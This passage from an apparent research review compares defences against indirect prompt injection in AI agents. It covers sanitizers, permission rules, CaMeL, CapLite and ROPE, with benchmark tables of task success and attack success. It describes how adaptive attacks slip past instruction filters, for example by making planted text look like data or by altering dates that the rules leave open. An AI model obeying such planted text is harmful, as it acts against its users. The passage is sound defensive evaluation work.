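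If that is right, Shukla and colleagues used eight user tasks, which would also explain why both defences scored 100% utility with no attack present. Undefended GPT-4o completed 69% of benign tasks in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues and 71.1% in tests by Betser and colleagues. The best of five undefended models in *AutoDojo* completed 89.5%, on three of the four settings. A perfect score would be much less surprising on eight easy tasks than on 97.

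The gain in utility is still large, at 39 cases against 20, but the 54 cases come from so few tasks that they are weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. The gain in security is five attacks in 54 and could easily be chance. The 20-point drop in Slack is two attacks out of ten. Shukla and colleagues attribute the drop to keeping the agent working where the built-in defence refuses on any suspicious content, and they accept that this lets a few more injections through.

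The more important result may be that 14 of the 54 AgentDojo attacks, about a quarter, succeeded against the targeted version. The same pipeline left no successful attacks on four of the researchers' own applications, but there they had tuned the edits against attacks they generated themselves, whereas AgentDojo's attacks came from someone else.

### Selective defences without an analyzer

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested "minimize and sanitize", a defence that covers every tool call but tries to remove only the harmful part. One language model, the minimizer, deletes from each outgoing call any private data that the user's task doesn't need. Another, the sanitizer, rewrites each tool result to leave out anything that resembles a planted instruction. The results are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

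| Defence | Benign task success | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The sanitizer alone stopped every attack and reduced benign task success by about 9 points. That loss may be partly noise, since the margins of error on the two scores are more than 5 points each. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks that got worse in at least two of three runs, and attributed two to the sanitizer's deletions and seven to the agent's mistakes.

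Adding the minimizer lowered utility by another 16 points and stopped no more attacks, because none were succeeding without it. It works much like the edits Shukla and colleagues use to strip data from messages, and it did the same damage by deleting details the task needed. The minimizer might still be worth having if an attack got past the sanitizer, but this experiment can't show that.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that AgentDojo's scoring understates utility under attack. In some cases the planted text replaces information the task depends on, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent can't complete the task with any defence. In another, the check requires exactly one new message in a user's inbox, so it fails an agent that sends the right message and then a second one. Fixing such faults raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% for one type of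 attack. Some of the same faults may have lowered the 37.0% and 72.2% that Shukla and colleagues report.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares five defences that decide action by action what an agent may do. In four of them, the agent's own model writes what the software then enforces. In Progent, it writes permission rules for each request. In IPIGuard, it plans a graph of tool calls before it reads any outside text. In DRIFT, it plans the expected steps, and the software checks the agent against them. In CaMeL, it writes a program in advance, which the software then runs.

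CapLite, their own system, avoids this by deriving its rules from the tools' names and descriptions. It treats a tool whose name begins with a verb such as "get" as reading and one whose name begins with "send" or "pay" as writing. It plans the writes before reading anything. A write goes ahead only if its recipient, amount or destination appears word for word in the user's request, or if the user confirms it.

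The researchers ran every defence on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small, and launched 13,935 attacks against each.

| Defence | Benign task success | Utility under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

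From Progent to CaMeL, each defence let through fewer attacks than the one above it but also completed fewer tasks. CapLite broke this pattern by beating CaMeL on every measure, though by only two or three points of utility. That is modest evidence that a better design can improve the trade-off, but CapLite still completed less than half as many benign tasks as the undefended agent.

Progent's rules were too loose in some cases and too strict in others. They let through 676 attacks but blocked 25% to 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack. CaMeL's failures mostly reduced utility, because small models often wrote programs that didn't run. DRIFT stopped every attack on four models, but that result means little because those models completed less than 10% of their tasks.

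With CapLite's check on recipients and amounts removed, benign task success on eight of the models rose by 5.6 points, and 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) succeeded. When the check is in place, CapLite has to ask for confirmation on some ordinary requests, such as when an employee writes "email Maria my leave dates" and Maria's address appears only in the staff directory. The evaluation counts every such question as a failure, and these questions account for 8% to 12% of CapLite's failed benign tasks. Most of its other failures came from poor planning by the small models.

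Even fixed rules mislabel some arguments. Xu and colleagues compared CapLite's rules with labels from a language model and found that they agreed on all 74 tools but on only 57 of the 79 arguments to write tools. CapLite's rules were stricter on five, such as the name of a new file, and looser on 17, mostly dates. Planted text can therefore still change the date of a booking. It can also change the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not try to protect.

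### Attacks written for the defence

Most of these results come from fixed attacks that the defences' designers could study in advance. *AutoDojo* adds an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites the planted text over six rounds with only each version's success rate as feedback. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases from three of AgentDojo's settings.

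| Defence | Benign task success | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter all try to recognise planted instructions, and they lost the most protection. The adapted text looks like ordinary data, so a filter for instructions has little to detect. DRIFT, Progent, ROPE and CaMeL restrict what the agent does, and they held up much better. (An adapted attack can score below a fixed one because the attacker has to write something new, even where the old text worked better.)

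The sanitizer also lost some of its protection under stronger attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it on the Slack tasks in three stages. None of the standard attacks worked, disguised attacks raised the cumulative success rate to 12.5%, and attacks written with knowledge of the defence raised it to 30.0%. The same three stages reached 75.5% against PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model.

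Shukla and colleagues' targeted hardening uses two kinds of edit. Their prompt rules and message stripping rely on a language model's judgement, so their protection would probably weaken against a patient attacker. Their lists of permitted tools and fixed destinations work whatever the text looks like, so such an attacker would not weaken them. The study doesn't show how much of the protection came from each kind.

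ROPE is the best evidence that selective protection can work with little loss of utility. It blocks a call only when a sensitive argument, such as a payment recipient, came from outside text instead of from the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced benign task success by 7 points, and adapted attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence, and adapted attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion on AgentDyn fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Four of *AutoDojo*'s six authors also created ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

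Of the 25 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE with GPT-4o-mini, 16 were in the Slack setting, where two other selective defences, AgenTRIM and the pipeline of Shukla and colleagues, also lost protection. Agents in that setting read web pages and post messages as part of their ordinary work.

The amount of detail in the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request stated every detail, and 54.2% of the time (13 of 24) when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Progent and DRIFT stayed below 11% on both kinds of task, partly because they often permitted only read-only tools when the request named no action. This restriction protects the user, but it also prevents the agent from carrying out a to-do list that requires changing anything.

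A defence has less room to improve security on newer models. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time and the adapted attack 1.8%. Adding ProtectAI lowered the adapted attack's success rate by only half a percentage point, to 1.3%, and cut benign task success by 19 points, from 70.2% to 50.9%.

### Whether targeting removes the trade-off or moves it

Suppose a share s of honest requests need a sensitive data path, and an edit spoils a share d of the requests it touches. Blanket hardening then spoils a share d of all honest requests, while targeted hardening spoils only s × d. The total loss is smaller, but it falls on people whose work depends on sensitive records. A payroll clerk who needs bonus figures for every request would lose the same share d under either approach.

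The HR figures fit this account. Blanket hardening lost 35.8 points and targeted hardening lost 23.1, so s is about 65%, a believable share for requests that need a personnel record. The email responder doesn't fit. Nearly all of its tasks involve reading private mail and sending a reply, so s should be close to 100%, and targeted hardening should have lost about as much as the 12 points that blanket hardening did, but it lost nothing. Either the targeted edits were gentler than the blanket ones, or the benign requests were too easy to reveal the damage.

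If the edits were gentler, targeting reduced the loss rather than just moving it. Betser and colleagues' finding that swapping the labels made both security and utility worse supports this, as does the small loss with ROPE. The gradual curve for AgenTRIM, the steady trade of completed tasks for blocked attacks in Xu and colleagues' comparison, and the HR assistant are evidence against it. The most likely explanation is that most agents start with some waste that targeting can remove without losing utility, and that the trade-off returns once the waste is gone.

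A test could separate these possibilities by sorting the benign requests, before hardening the application, into those that a correct run can complete without sending sensitive data anywhere and those that require sending some. The researchers would write one set of edits at several levels of strictness, then apply each level both to every agent and only to the marked paths. Using the same wording for both would correct the main weakness of the existing ablation, where the blanket edits were also cruder.

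A separate attacker would then adapt to each version without seeing the analysis, and some of the attacks would need only tools that the analysis had left unmarked. The researchers would compare versions with about the same attack success rate, because a targeted version could otherwise complete more tasks just by letting more attacks through. If targeting removes the trade-off, the targeted version should complete more tasks than the blanket version in both groups of requests. If targeting only shifts the lost utility to other requests, it should do better in the first group and lose as much utility as blanket hardening in the second. If its advantage comes from leaving the unmarked tools unprotected, the advantage should shrink or disappear when the attacker uses those tools.

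The test would also need enough attacks to support a claim that none succeed. With zero successes in 54 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 attempts without a success.
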